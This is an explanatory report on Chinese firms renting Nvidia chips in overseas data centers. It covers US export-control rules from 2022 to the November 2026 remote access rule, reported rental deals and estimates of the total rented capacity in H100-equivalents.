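# How much advanced computing power Chinese firms rent in overseas data centers

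## How renting chips abroad works and what US law has allowed

Chinese AI companies use computing power both inside China and abroad. The supply in China consists of chips that firms bought before US restrictions took hold, weaker models that Nvidia later designed for the Chinese market, chips from domestic makers such as Huawei, and some smuggled chips. Abroad, Chinese firms rent computing power that other companies own in data centers in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Japan and elsewhere, and use it over a network. US export controls block most shipments of Nvidia's best processors to China, but until November 2026 they did little to restrict renting. Nobody publishes how much capacity Chinese firms rent. Outside estimates range from the equivalent of about 0.6 million to 9 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the yardstick, and several central estimates are near 1 million.

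The gap exists because the controls apply when a chip changes place or owner. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, began to require a licence for shipping advanced AI chips to China. In October 2023 it tightened the technical limits, which Nvidia had met with slightly altered chips, and extended the licence requirement to more destinations. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) says the 2023 rules also apply worldwide to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a licence to buy H100s too. But a chip rented in Malaysia stays there and still belongs to a company that was free to buy it, so these rules don't cover the rental.

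BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that its export regulations do not cover providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Tan called the Chinese rentals "perfectly legal" under the law as of May 2026, even in data centers inside the United States (*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, 2026).

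### From the purchase order to the finished model

A rental begins when an operator with no Chinese parent company orders and installs Nvidia servers. The operator may be a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Oracle), a neocloud (a newer company whose main business is renting out AI chips) or a local data-center firm. BIS noted in its 2025 framework that one party may own the building, another may own the chips, and others may run the security or use the computing power. This makes rentals hard to trace, because the buyer in a sales record may not be the company that runs jobs on the chips.

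The Chinese company, or its overseas subsidiary, then signs a lease. According to Tan, Chinese customers have reserved much of the planned capacity in Southeast Asia under contracts of five to seven years. Few AI chips stay competitive for longer than that, so these tenants are almost in the position of owners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud* describes other customers who share capacity, receive limited allocations, have little freedom to customize the system and sometimes have to queue. Anyone adding up rented chips has to decide how to count a cluster that one firm holds around the clock for years alongside a few thousand chip-hours that another buys when they are available.

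Next the tenant sends its training data to the site over the network or carries it there on hard drives, as engineers from one Chinese company did when they flew to Malaysia. Training the model there produces a file of weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a single drive. The company can then bring the weights back to China and run the model on local chips, according to Financial Times reporting cited in TechRound's *Why Are AI Companies Moving AI Training Locations?*

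A Chinese firm might train its models abroad and serve users at home because the two jobs have different requirements. Training a large model ties thousands of fast chips together for weeks or months and relies heavily on software that Nvidia has refined for years. Answering users' requests, called inference, can be split into many small jobs that weaker chips can share. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, the research group Epoch AI's best guess is that Chinese labs use domestic chips fairly often for inference but rarely for pre-training large models, which is the first stage of training and usually the one that needs the most computing power.

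Chinese data rules also keep some work in China. According to The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprinted Financial Times report, the companies may not move private data out of China, so a firm that tailors a model to a Chinese client's records has to train it there. Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, also use Southeast Asian data centers to serve customers outside China. Some of the rented capacity therefore runs finished models instead of training new ones.

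### Whether distance gets in the way

*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how much computing power Chinese firms rent overseas. It argues that they probably cannot use this computing power for large-scale training because of latency, the delay in sending data over a distance. A reader replied in a comment that the delay between China and a foreign data center should not hinder training, and that the rules against sending Chinese user data abroad are likely the bigger barrier.

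An engineer's distance from the data center matters little in an ordinary training run. The chips must swap intermediate results constantly, and a slow link would leave them idle, but those swaps happen between racks inside one site. An engineer in Hangzhou only sends instructions and reads progress reports, so a delay of a tenth of a second has little effect on a job that lasts two months. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance appear to have relied primarily on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

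Latency would matter if a company tried to join chips in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan into a single training run, because it would have to cope with the delay between sites. A million rented chips are therefore a collection of separate clusters rather than one machine. The total still measures how much computing Chinese firms can buy in a year, but the size of the largest single site is a better guide to how large a model they can train.

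### Counting in H100s

AI chips differ so much in speed that simply counting them is of little use. ChinaTalk, following Epoch AI, converts them into H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by that of one H100, which is about 1,979 trillion. On this scale, the newer B200 counts as about 2.5 H100e, and the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market, counts as about 0.15.

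US regulations use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it operates on. For the H100 working on 8-bit numbers, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Multiplying by bit length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it works on shorter numbers. The H100 runs half as fast on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is the same. Chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more fall into the most tightly controlled class, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. Dividing a legal limit in TPP by 15,800 gives the equivalent number of H100s.

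Both units measure only arithmetic performance. The H20 scores low, but ChinaTalk acknowledges that it is arguably better than an H100 at inference because Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory. H100e is a better guide to training capacity than to inference capacity, so it is a tolerable unit for the computing power that Chinese firms rent, largely to train models.

### Attempts to close the gap, 2024 to mid-2026

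The Biden administration made the first attempt to oversee these rentals in January 2024, when it proposed a know-your-customer rule. The rule would have required US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report when those customers trained powerful models. It would not have forbidden ordinary rentals, and ChinaTalk was still urging the Commerce Department to implement the rule when it published its estimate. BIS had a stronger option, since it could attach conditions on renting to the licences it granted for chip exports. Tan notes that it had not done so, and suspects that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat.

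In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued a far more ambitious framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, then relaxed the requirement by tiers. Companies from eighteen allies, including Japan, could generally keep buying without a licence if they certified compliance with certain terms. The existing restrictions on China and the rest of Group D:5 stayed in place. The countries in between, including Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia, each received a cap of 790 million TPP of installed chips for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. BIS could double the cap for a government that gave security assurances. Data-center companies that passed a security review could install chips outside the cap. By 2027 each such company could have had 5.06 billion TPP in a single country, or about 320,000 H100s.

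The text of the framework that BIS published in the Federal Register supports a narrower reading than some accounts, which suggest it would have stopped Chinese firms from renting. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), one of the framework's aims was to "wholly restrict" China's access to advanced computing. The technology site TechSpot reported that the rule would have treated overseas leasing to Chinese customers as a violation of export controls.

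In allied countries, a buyer had to certify that it would not, without BIS's permission, rent companies from outside the allied group computing "sufficient to train" a model that had unpublished weights and took at least 10²⁶ operations to train. BIS exempted any such model that needed less computing than it would take to match the best openly published model. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak 16-bit speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so about 32,000 H100s would need 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. The certificate did not cover a Chinese customer who rented much less than that.

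The rule also extended US jurisdiction to the weights of such models wherever a company had trained them on US-controlled chips, and BIS would have presumptively denied licences to send those weights to China. This control had a gap too, because it did not cover published weights, and several leading Chinese labs publish theirs.

In Malaysia and the other middle-tier countries, the cap would have been the main restriction, because it would have left fewer chips for anyone to rent. BIS could also attach further conditions to individual licences and to the data centers it had vetted, so particular Chinese tenants might still have lost access. On the whole, TechSpot's description overstates the rule. The rule limited rentals large enough to train a frontier model and restricted the supply of chips for smaller ones, but the provisions that BIS set out for chip buyers contained no general ban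 on leasing to Chinese firms.

None of this took effect, because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS also promised to rescind the rule formally and replace it later. In guidance issued the same day, BIS warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaching US controls. In a separate document that covered renting, it said that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a foreign data center would train models for parties headquartered in China and that the models would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. Ordinary commercial rentals remained lawful.

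Congress meanwhile considered the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote access so that BIS could require a licence for cloud services as well as hardware. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate. The House passed the revised bill by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. By Tan's account, it had still passed only the House in May. Within days of the House vote, the administration eased its policy on direct sales. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it began to consider, case by case, exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200.

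### The 2026 remote access rule

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took eighteen months. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force on November 19, 2026, and formally rescinded the earlier rule. Unusually, BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the new rule.

The rule restricts rentals by controlling the chips, without redefining cloud computing as an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data center that provides a "significant" volume of computing, directly or indirectly, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Group D:5 or Macau. BIS reviews applications case by case. The requirement covers exports and transfers abroad but not sales within the United States, so it seems to leave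 Chinese firms free to rent from data centers on US soil. The bill in Congress would cover those rentals as well.

"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 760 H100s or roughly 300 B200s, far below the 50,000 H100s that the Diffusion Rule would have allowed a whole country. An operator must add up the computing at a single data center or across "linked data centers", meaning sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by spreading one large tenant over ten connected halls. Ten unconnected sites might each stay under it, but a tenant would struggle to train one large model across them.

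An operator that bought its chips for other customers also needs a licence if it later rents more than the threshold amount to Chinese firms. Data centers that already rented that much to Chinese firms before the control was published have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue, or they "face future export restrictions".

Under a separate requirement, exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt, subject to monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption applies only to this country requirement. An American hyperscaler can send chips to its own site in Malaysia without a country licence,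 but the text contains no similar exemption for renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold.

The data-center licence has its own exemption for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. BIS says these do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could cover a large share of the computing rented by a company like ByteDance, whose apps depend on recommendation. The same chips can also train language models, so the exemption's effect will depend largely on how an operator is supposed to verify what its tenant is running.

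The legal status of remote access before the new rule remains in dispute. Morrison Foerster writes that the rule makes "significant but contestable assertions" about earlier data centers that gave Chinese companies such access. Wiley's lawyers take the traditional view that US export controls did not bar it before November 2026. A stricter view could plausibly rest on the wording of the 2023 controls, which BIS describes as covering transactions "on behalf of" Chinese-headquartered entities. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that on May 31, 2026, BIS reaffirmed that those controls apply worldwide and have done so since November 17, 2023. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, the same guidance told bona fide data-center operators that, until further notice, they need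 not stop using chips they already had if they otherwise complied with the regulations. An operator that merely rented spare capacity to a Chinese customer looks safe on either reading, but one that ordered thousands of servers to fill a single Chinese tenant's contract appears to face more legal risk.

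## Evidence from reported deals and data centers

Chinese firms and the companies that rent chips to them seldom announce their contracts. Information about individual deals comes mostly from journalists with industry sources and a few analysts who follow data-center construction. About a dozen cases have come to light since 2023, and only four include a count of chips or servers. For a fifth, by far the largest, the amount of computing power has to be estimated from a figure in megawatts.

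The B300, the B200's successor, also counts as about 2.5 H100e because Nvidia mainly improved its memory and 4-bit speed, which H100e doesn't measure. The GB200 and GB300 are the same two chips packaged with one of Nvidia's general-purpose processors.

### First reports, 2023 and 2024

*Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* (2023), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports an early case. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, which was on a US trade blacklist, had rented access to Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, through third parties. The paper doesn't give the number of chips or their location.

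The evidence about Chinese state bodies is thinner. Tan counts at least eleven state-linked entities that have sought restricted US technology through cloud services in third countries. Their requests are good evidence of demand but don't establish that any provider granted them.

In 2024, The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use inside the United States, making it the first large commercial tenant identified. Gardizy's *China's Nvidia Loophole* attributed this to two people with knowledge of the arrangement. China Telecom, a state-owned carrier, had sought a similar deal. TweakTown's *Loophole* relied on the same two anonymous sources, so it adds no confirmation. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025), published by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chips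 and data centers, provides better support. It said the firm believed ByteDance was Oracle's largest customer for AI chips and had "a few sizeable deals" in the US, notably in Northern Virginia.

### Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan in 2025

In June 2025, The Wall Street Journal published the most detailed account of a single rental. According to Asia Times' retelling, four engineers flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 Nvidia servers at a Malaysian data center. They made the trip in March and planned to take the finished models back to China, according to Fortune's *Malaysia is verifying media reports that the country is being used* (2025). If each server held eight chips, as Nvidia's standard server does, the rental would total about 2,400 chips. That is 2,400 H100e if they were H100s and about 6,000 H100e if they were B200s.

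Malaysia's trade ministry said it was checking whether anyone had broken domestic law. It also said that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods in Malaysia and that data centers there "are free to make their own commercial decisions". Beijing said it required Chinese firms to follow local laws, and objected to anyone coercing other countries into limiting their dealings with China. Neither government denied that the episode happened. But the engineers came to do a particular job, and the servers may have gone to another customer when it ended.

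In November 2025 the Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, was using about 2,300 Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the B200) in an Indonesian data center to train AI systems for finance and science. At the B200's rate, that is about 5,750 H100e. Tan considers this enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too small to train a new one. The second claim seems too strong. At 40 percent of peak speed, the cluster would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, a little under a fifth of the Diffusion Rule's 10²⁶ threshold for large models. The best models of 2026 probably need far more than that, but a cluster of this size could train a respectable model from scratch.

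The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their leading models, Qwen and Doubao, in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, Singapore-based data-center operators told the Financial Times that Chinese demand had grown since April 2025, when the US tightened its restrictions on Nvidia's H20 chip. DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the US ban, still trained in China.

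People in the data-center business describe Chinese firms training AI models abroad and then using them at home. Operators know who their tenants are, but they also gain when the market looks busy. Gary Wojtaszek, a director of the Chinese data-center company GDS, told Asia Times that a Chinese firm can't import the chips, "but you can export your data to train your model" and then bring the model home. He has a stake in the trade, since he also sits on the board of DayOne, GDS's former international arm, whose largest customer is ByteDance, according to SemiAnalysis. In August 2026 several data-center insiders told the Chinese magazine Caijing that many AI companies had settled on training abroad and running the models at home, according to Wallstreetcn's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. Another said he had spent the past year or two helping Chinese companies inspect AI data centers in Southeast Asia.

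These accounts are strong evidence that Chinese firms commonly rent advanced computing power in overseas data centers, but none includes the number of chips. Alibaba and ByteDance are probably among the biggest tenants.

Tencent's deal is better defined. In December 2025, Tan writes, the company agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, or 37,500 H100e. That is $80,000 per chip. A B200 installed in a large system cost about $70,000, based on the Malaysian project that ByteDance planned a few months later. Nobody would pay more than that to rent one for a year, so the contract almost certainly runs for several years. We can't tell from the price how many of the 15,000 chips were running when Tencent signed.

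### ByteDance and Aolani

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. Tanna and Christy, summarizing the story for Reuters, attribute it to people familiar with the matter and write that the hardware would likely cost more than $2.5 billion. The order consisted of 500 GB200 racks, according to TechRepublic's *ByteDance’s $2.5B AI Chip Deal Tests US Export Controls* (2026). Nvidia puts 72 chips in each rack, which gives the same total of 36,000. Together the chips are equivalent to about 90,000 H100s.

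Many outlets wrote as if ByteDance already had the cluster. The Standard ran the headline *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips, WSJ reports*, but its article gave the $2.5 billion figure on the condition that "the plan goes through". An Aolani spokesman told the Journal that the company was then operating about $100 million worth of hardware. At $70,000 per chip, that would buy about 1,400 B200s, or 4 percent of the planned number, and Aolani did not say that ByteDance was using the hardware. It is unclear how much of the rest arrived before the rules changed in November 2026.

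The companies' statements support the view that the project was real. Aolani told Reuters that it fully complied with export controls and aimed to serve several companies across Asia and beyond. Nvidia said of cloud companies in general that the export rules, by design, "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries", and that its teams review every cloud partner before approving it to receive products. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* reports that Nvidia had no objection to the deal itself and considered it in line with US export controls. ByteDance did not immediately respond to Reuters.

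According to the Journal's sources, ByteDance wanted the chips for research and development outside China and to meet growing AI demand from its customers worldwide. ByteDance was also in talks for more capacity in Indonesia, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*.

### The Oracle cluster in Southeast Asia

These projects are all much smaller than one that SemiAnalysis described in June 2025. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues credit Oracle's relationship with ByteDance for the rise of Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, as the world's second-largest AI hub. They forecast that what they believe to be the two companies' largest "co-cluster" would reach 600 to 700 megawatts within a year and perhaps 2,000 by 2028.

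If a B300 takes about 2.6 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, 650 megawatts would run 250,000 of them by mid-2026, or about 600,000 H100e. The same power would run about 460,000 older H100s, at roughly 1.4 kilowatts each. The choice of chip therefore matters less to the estimate than whether the site reached its forecast size and how much of it runs AI chips for ByteDance.

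The evidence on both questions is indirect. SemiAnalysis maintains a site-by-site model of the world's data centers, with dated pictures of the sites, and buildings and power equipment of that size are hard to hide. But the pictures don't show who rents the chips. SemiAnalysis writes that it is "widely believed" that most of Oracle's AI chips in Southeast Asia go to ByteDance, which is weaker evidence than a contract or a named witness.

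The word "co-cluster" also makes it unclear whether the 600 to 700 megawatts include data halls that ByteDance leases itself. According to SemiAnalysis, ByteDance is the largest customer of DayOne, one of Oracle's main data-center partners in Asia, and Oracle is the second largest. So ByteDance leases space directly as well as renting chips from Oracle. If the figure includes those halls, part of the power may go to ordinary servers or older chips, since ByteDance could not lawfully buy H100s or B200s to put there.

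SemiAnalysis expected DayOne to have somewhat more than 1,000 megawatts under contract within a year, with half of it operating. Even if all of that operating capacity had gone to this cluster, it would probably have fallen short of the 600 megawatts needed, so other developers would have had to host the rest. That is possible, because ByteDance was working with several developers, and DayOne had shown that it could build nearly 100 megawatts from scratch and bring it into full operation in under a year.

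Oracle's investment pledge is harder to reconcile with the full figure of 250,000 B300s. Lim (2024) reported in *Malaysia bags another cloud deal from U.S. Big Tech* that Oracle pledged in October 2024 to invest $6.5 billion in Malaysia. At Aolani's price per chip, that would buy only about 90,000 B300s, while 250,000 would cost about $17 billion. If the full figure is right, Oracle must have spent far more than it pledged. The pledge doesn't rule the cluster out, because Oracle's plans grew quickly after 2024 and the hub extends into Singapore and the Indonesian island of Batam.

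A very large Oracle operation for ByteDance in the region is likely. The figure of 600,000 H100e comes from converting a year-ahead forecast of electrical power, so it deserves much less confidence than the count for Tencent.

### Moonshot and Thailand

In July 2026, days after the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had "acquired GB300-equipped servers and has accessed GB300s in Thailand", probably to train its models. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* quotes the post. Chiacu, reporting for Reuters, paraphrases it as saying that Moonshot acquired the servers and used them in Thailand. The original wording could also mean two sets of chips, one bought and one rented. The difference matters because buying GB300s without a licence broke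 US rules, whereas renting them in Thailand was generally legal at the time.

Kratsios did not say how many chips were involved and published no evidence. Moonshot did not immediately respond to Reuters. In the same post, Kratsios claimed that Moonshot had stolen from Anthropic's model, which the Chinese embassy rejected, according to TVB News' *Chinese embassy refutes US claim Moonshot steals from Anthropic model* (2026). According to Wallstreetcn's account, the foreign ministry replied the next day by objecting in general terms to the politicization of technology and did not address the chips in Thailand.

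The Information soon published a different account of how Moonshot trained K3. Its sources, described as people with knowledge of the matter, said Moonshot had used Blackwell chips in the data centers of two Chinese firms that owned them, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*. Neither firm had enough chips, so Moonshot had to link eight-chip servers across separate sites. Both accounts could be true if Moonshot used Thailand for earlier experiments or for part of the work. But if the main training run used the two firms' chips, K3 is mostly evidence of chips that entered China despite the controls. BIS has opened a formal investigation into Chinese firms' access to advanced US chips, a spokesperson told The Information.

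Moonshot did respond to a later report, about a rental inside China. In November 2026 Bloomberg described financing documents under which Moonshot would pay about $65 million to rent 32 servers with B300 chips in the western city of Qingyang. Moonshot disputed the documents and said it had no business relationship with the servers' owner, according to Stan (2026), in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*. The deal would involve only about 256 chips, which don't count as overseas capacity. Bloomberg put the price at roughly 350 percent above the going rate in the United States, which gives Chinese companies a strong reason to rent abroad if they can.

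### Adding up the named deals

| Date | Tenant and place | Who reported it | Chips | H100e | Status when reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | iFlytek, place unknown | CSIS | A100s, no count | Unknown | In use |
| 2024 | ByteDance, United States | The Information, from two people with knowledge | No count | Unknown | In use |
| 2024 | Eleven state-linked entities, third countries | Tan | No count | Unknown | Sought |
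| June 2025 | Unnamed company, Malaysia | Wall Street Journal | About 300 servers, or 2,400 chips | 2,400 if H100s | In use |
| November 2025 | INF Tech, Indonesia | Wall Street Journal | 2,300 Blackwells | 5,750 | In use |
| November 2025 | Alibaba and ByteDance, Southeast Asia | Financial Times, partly from data-center operators | No count | Unknown | In use |
| December 2025 | Tencent, Japan | Tan | 15,000 B200s | 37,500 | Agreed |
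| March 2026 | ByteDance through Aolani, Malaysia | Wall Street Journal, from people familiar with the plan | 36,000 B200s | 90,000 | Planned |
| Mid-2026 | ByteDance through Oracle, Southeast Asia | Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, from their data-center model | 600–700 megawatts, or about 250,000 B300s | About 600,000 | Forecast in June 2025 |
| July 2026 | Moonshot, Thailand | White House official | GB300s, no count | Unknown | Alleged use |

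Without the Oracle cluster, the deals with a reported chip count add up to about 136,000 H100e. The Oracle cluster alone would be more than four times as large, at 600,000 H100e, so any total based on press reports depends mostly on one research firm's forecast. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the likely total at about 670,000 H100e "if reports are accurate", and the Oracle cluster would equal about 90% of that.

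Only about 8,000 H100e, or 6 percent of the 136,000, were reported as already in use. These are the engineers' servers in Malaysia and INF Tech's cluster. The rest comes from Tencent's agreement and the Aolani plan. The 8,000 is a safe minimum but not a very useful one, because it leaves out everything that Alibaba and ByteDance were already running in Southeast Asia. For late 2026, 136,000 is a more realistic minimum, provided that Tencent's provider and Aolani installed what they had planned.

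Reporters have found the larger deals. Even the smallest rental counted here is about three times the roughly 760 H100s at which the 2026 remote access rule begins to apply. A start-up that rents 500 chips in Bangkok is unlikely to make the news, but hundreds of such contracts could add up to as much computing power as the Aolani rental.

Large tenants can also be hard to identify. Alibaba reaches Nvidia chips in Malaysia through a Singaporean company called Megaspeed, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed. The two companies deal through a Singaporean shell company controlled by a Cayman Islands entity that Alibaba ultimately owns, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips*. Alibaba and Megaspeed either declined to comment or did not respond. Another firm, Speedmatrix, operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, according to a New York Times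 report cited by Tan Ai Leng (2026) in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*.

Some errors could instead make the total too high. ByteDance appears in four rows of the table, and the chips it used to train Doubao in 2025 may well be Oracle's, so a future count for one row could include chips already counted in another. A tenant may also leave reserved chips idle for weeks or sublet them. Converting a number of rented chips into an amount of training would require knowing how many hours the chips run and what they run, and the reports contain almost no information about either.

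## Estimates of the total from chip counts and simulations

Press reports cover only the deals journalists found. Three analyses from 2026 try to estimate the total that Chinese firms rent. ChinaTalk ran a simulation in April, Cassia King calculated upper and lower bounds in May in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published a projection in October. There seems to be no published total from 2023, 2024 or 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another think tank, estimated how many chips smugglers took to China in 2024, not how much computing power Chinese firms rented overseas. SemiAnalysis's June 2025 forecast covered a single cluster.

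### ChinaTalk's simulation

ChinaTalk tried to count every AI chip that Chinese firms owned or could use. For the chips they use remotely, it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly picks a random value from a plausible range for each uncertain input and calculates the total. The median result was 1,026,000 H100e, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

ChinaTalk's main inputs were ranges for individual clusters in Southeast Asia, including projects by Tencent and Alibaba and the Oracle cluster for ByteDance in Johor, which it calls the "biggest variable". INF Tech's range was narrow because its chip count was known. ChinaTalk then used tender documents and other reports to allow for data centers in the United States, Europe and the rest of Asia, and applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals.

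Repeating the calculation more often wouldn't make it more accurate, because the result depends on the ranges the analyst chose. For example, ChinaTalk's similar simulation of smuggling first gave a median of 240,000 H100e for 2025. After news broke that executives at the server maker Supermicro had allegedly schemed to supply Chinese buyers with $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, ChinaTalk raised its lower limit, and the median rose to 312,000.

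The Oracle cluster matters even more for rentals. ChinaTalk published its code and a table of inputs, but its article doesn't give the cluster's range or the size of the multiplier. A rough reconstruction from the reported deals gives 736,000 H100e, with 600,000 from the Oracle cluster and 136,000 from the other counted deals. ChinaTalk's median is 290,000 higher. The difference could be a fixed amount for other data centers or the effect of multiplying everything by about 1.4.

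| Size of the Oracle cluster (H100e) | Total with 290,000 added | Total with everything multiplied by about 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 1,026,000 | 1,026,000 |
| 300,000 | 726,000 | 608,000 |
| None | 426,000 | 190,000 |

On these assumptions, halving the cluster lowers the total by about 30 to 40 percent, and removing it puts the total well below ChinaTalk's lower limit. ChinaTalk's actual inputs will differ, but the total in any simulation with one input this large will be similarly sensitive to it.

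An extra 290,000 H100e is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes reporting that Megaspeed, Alibaba's supplier in Malaysia, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. Nvidia found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. If those 86,000 are the same mix of models that Epoch AI assumes for the missing 50,000, they amount to about 190,000 H100e, so this one little-known provider could supply about two thirds of the extra 290,000. However, nobody has published how many of the chips serve Chinese customers, and ChinaTalk may already have counted some under Alibaba.

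There is little evidence for choosing the multiplier. ChinaTalk asked all four major American cloud companies what share of their computing served Chinese firms, and none would say. It considers neoclouds the least understood part of the market. It had heard many stories of Chinese customers pressing neoclouds for capacity, but didn't know how many neoclouds had agreed.

To estimate chip smuggling, Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10 and 80 percent of smuggled chips, with a median of 25 percent, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The Oracle cluster is so large that few others of its size could have gone undetected. But if the same detection rates applied to the other rentals, the 136,000 H100e in known deals would imply a total of 170,000 to 1.4 million, or 544,000 at the median rate. Adding Oracle's 600,000 would bring the total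 to between about 770,000 and 2 million, or about 1.1 million at the median rate.

That is close to ChinaTalk's result, but renting is only loosely comparable to smuggling. Because renting was generally legal, the parties had less to hide than smugglers, but prosecutors also had no reason to look for them. The exercise mainly shows that reasonable choices of multiplier could nearly double the total or cut it by a third.

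### King's ceiling and floor

King began with the world's supply of AI chips. According to Epoch AI's data, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold about 20 million H100e between 2022 and the end of 2025. She subtracted sales to China and to companies that don't provide cloud services, which left about 16 million. She then subtracted the computing power set aside for leading American AI labs, which left about 11 million. She included lab data centers that opened as late as May 2026, because operators need three to six months to test and commission new chips.

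Finally, she sorted through a category that Epoch AI labels "Other", meaning Nvidia's customers apart from the hyperscalers, the cloud company CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI. She estimated that anyone could commercially rent about 9 million H100e.

Chinese firms could use 9 million H100e only if they rented all of the commercially available supply. King calls the figure outsized compared with what journalists have reported. It is more useful for putting smaller estimates in context. If Chinese firms rent about 1 million H100e, they have roughly a ninth of that supply, a large share but not an implausible one for the world's second-largest AI industry. The ceiling covers only chips sold by the end of 2025, so a ceiling for December 2026 would have to include another year of sales.

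King's lower bound of 670,000 H100e, which she also thought was close to the true figure, almost certainly includes a large allowance for the Oracle cluster, since the other counted deals total only 136,000. If the cluster turned out to be half its forecast size, the lower bound would fall by 300,000 H100e.

Treating 670,000 as both the minimum and the most likely value has a second problem. Even if every report were accurate, the sum would leave out rentals that no journalist had found, so the true total should be higher. The figure is better understood as an estimate of the reported deals, including some that had not been completed. It is too uncertain to be a minimum, and probably too low to be a best guess if the Oracle forecast was right.

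### The Institute for Progress projection

Press accounts of the Institute for Progress report agree on the main numbers. The report put the computing power available to China at 4.6 million H100e in 2026 and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews's *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), which summarizes a South China Morning Post story. Remote access would grow from 1.0 million to 2.8 million. Both projections are for the end of the year and assume that trends from before the November 2026 rule continue, according to 정 (2026), in *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존"...통제 시 큰 타격 예상*.

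정, citing The Wall Street Journal, also reports that the institute attributed about 24 percent of Chinese AI computing to remote access and about 22 percent to smuggled chips. The 24 percent figure doesn't quite match the totals, since 1.0 million is only 22 percent of 4.6 million. Rounding can't explain the difference, because even 1.05 million out of 4.55 million is just 23 percent.

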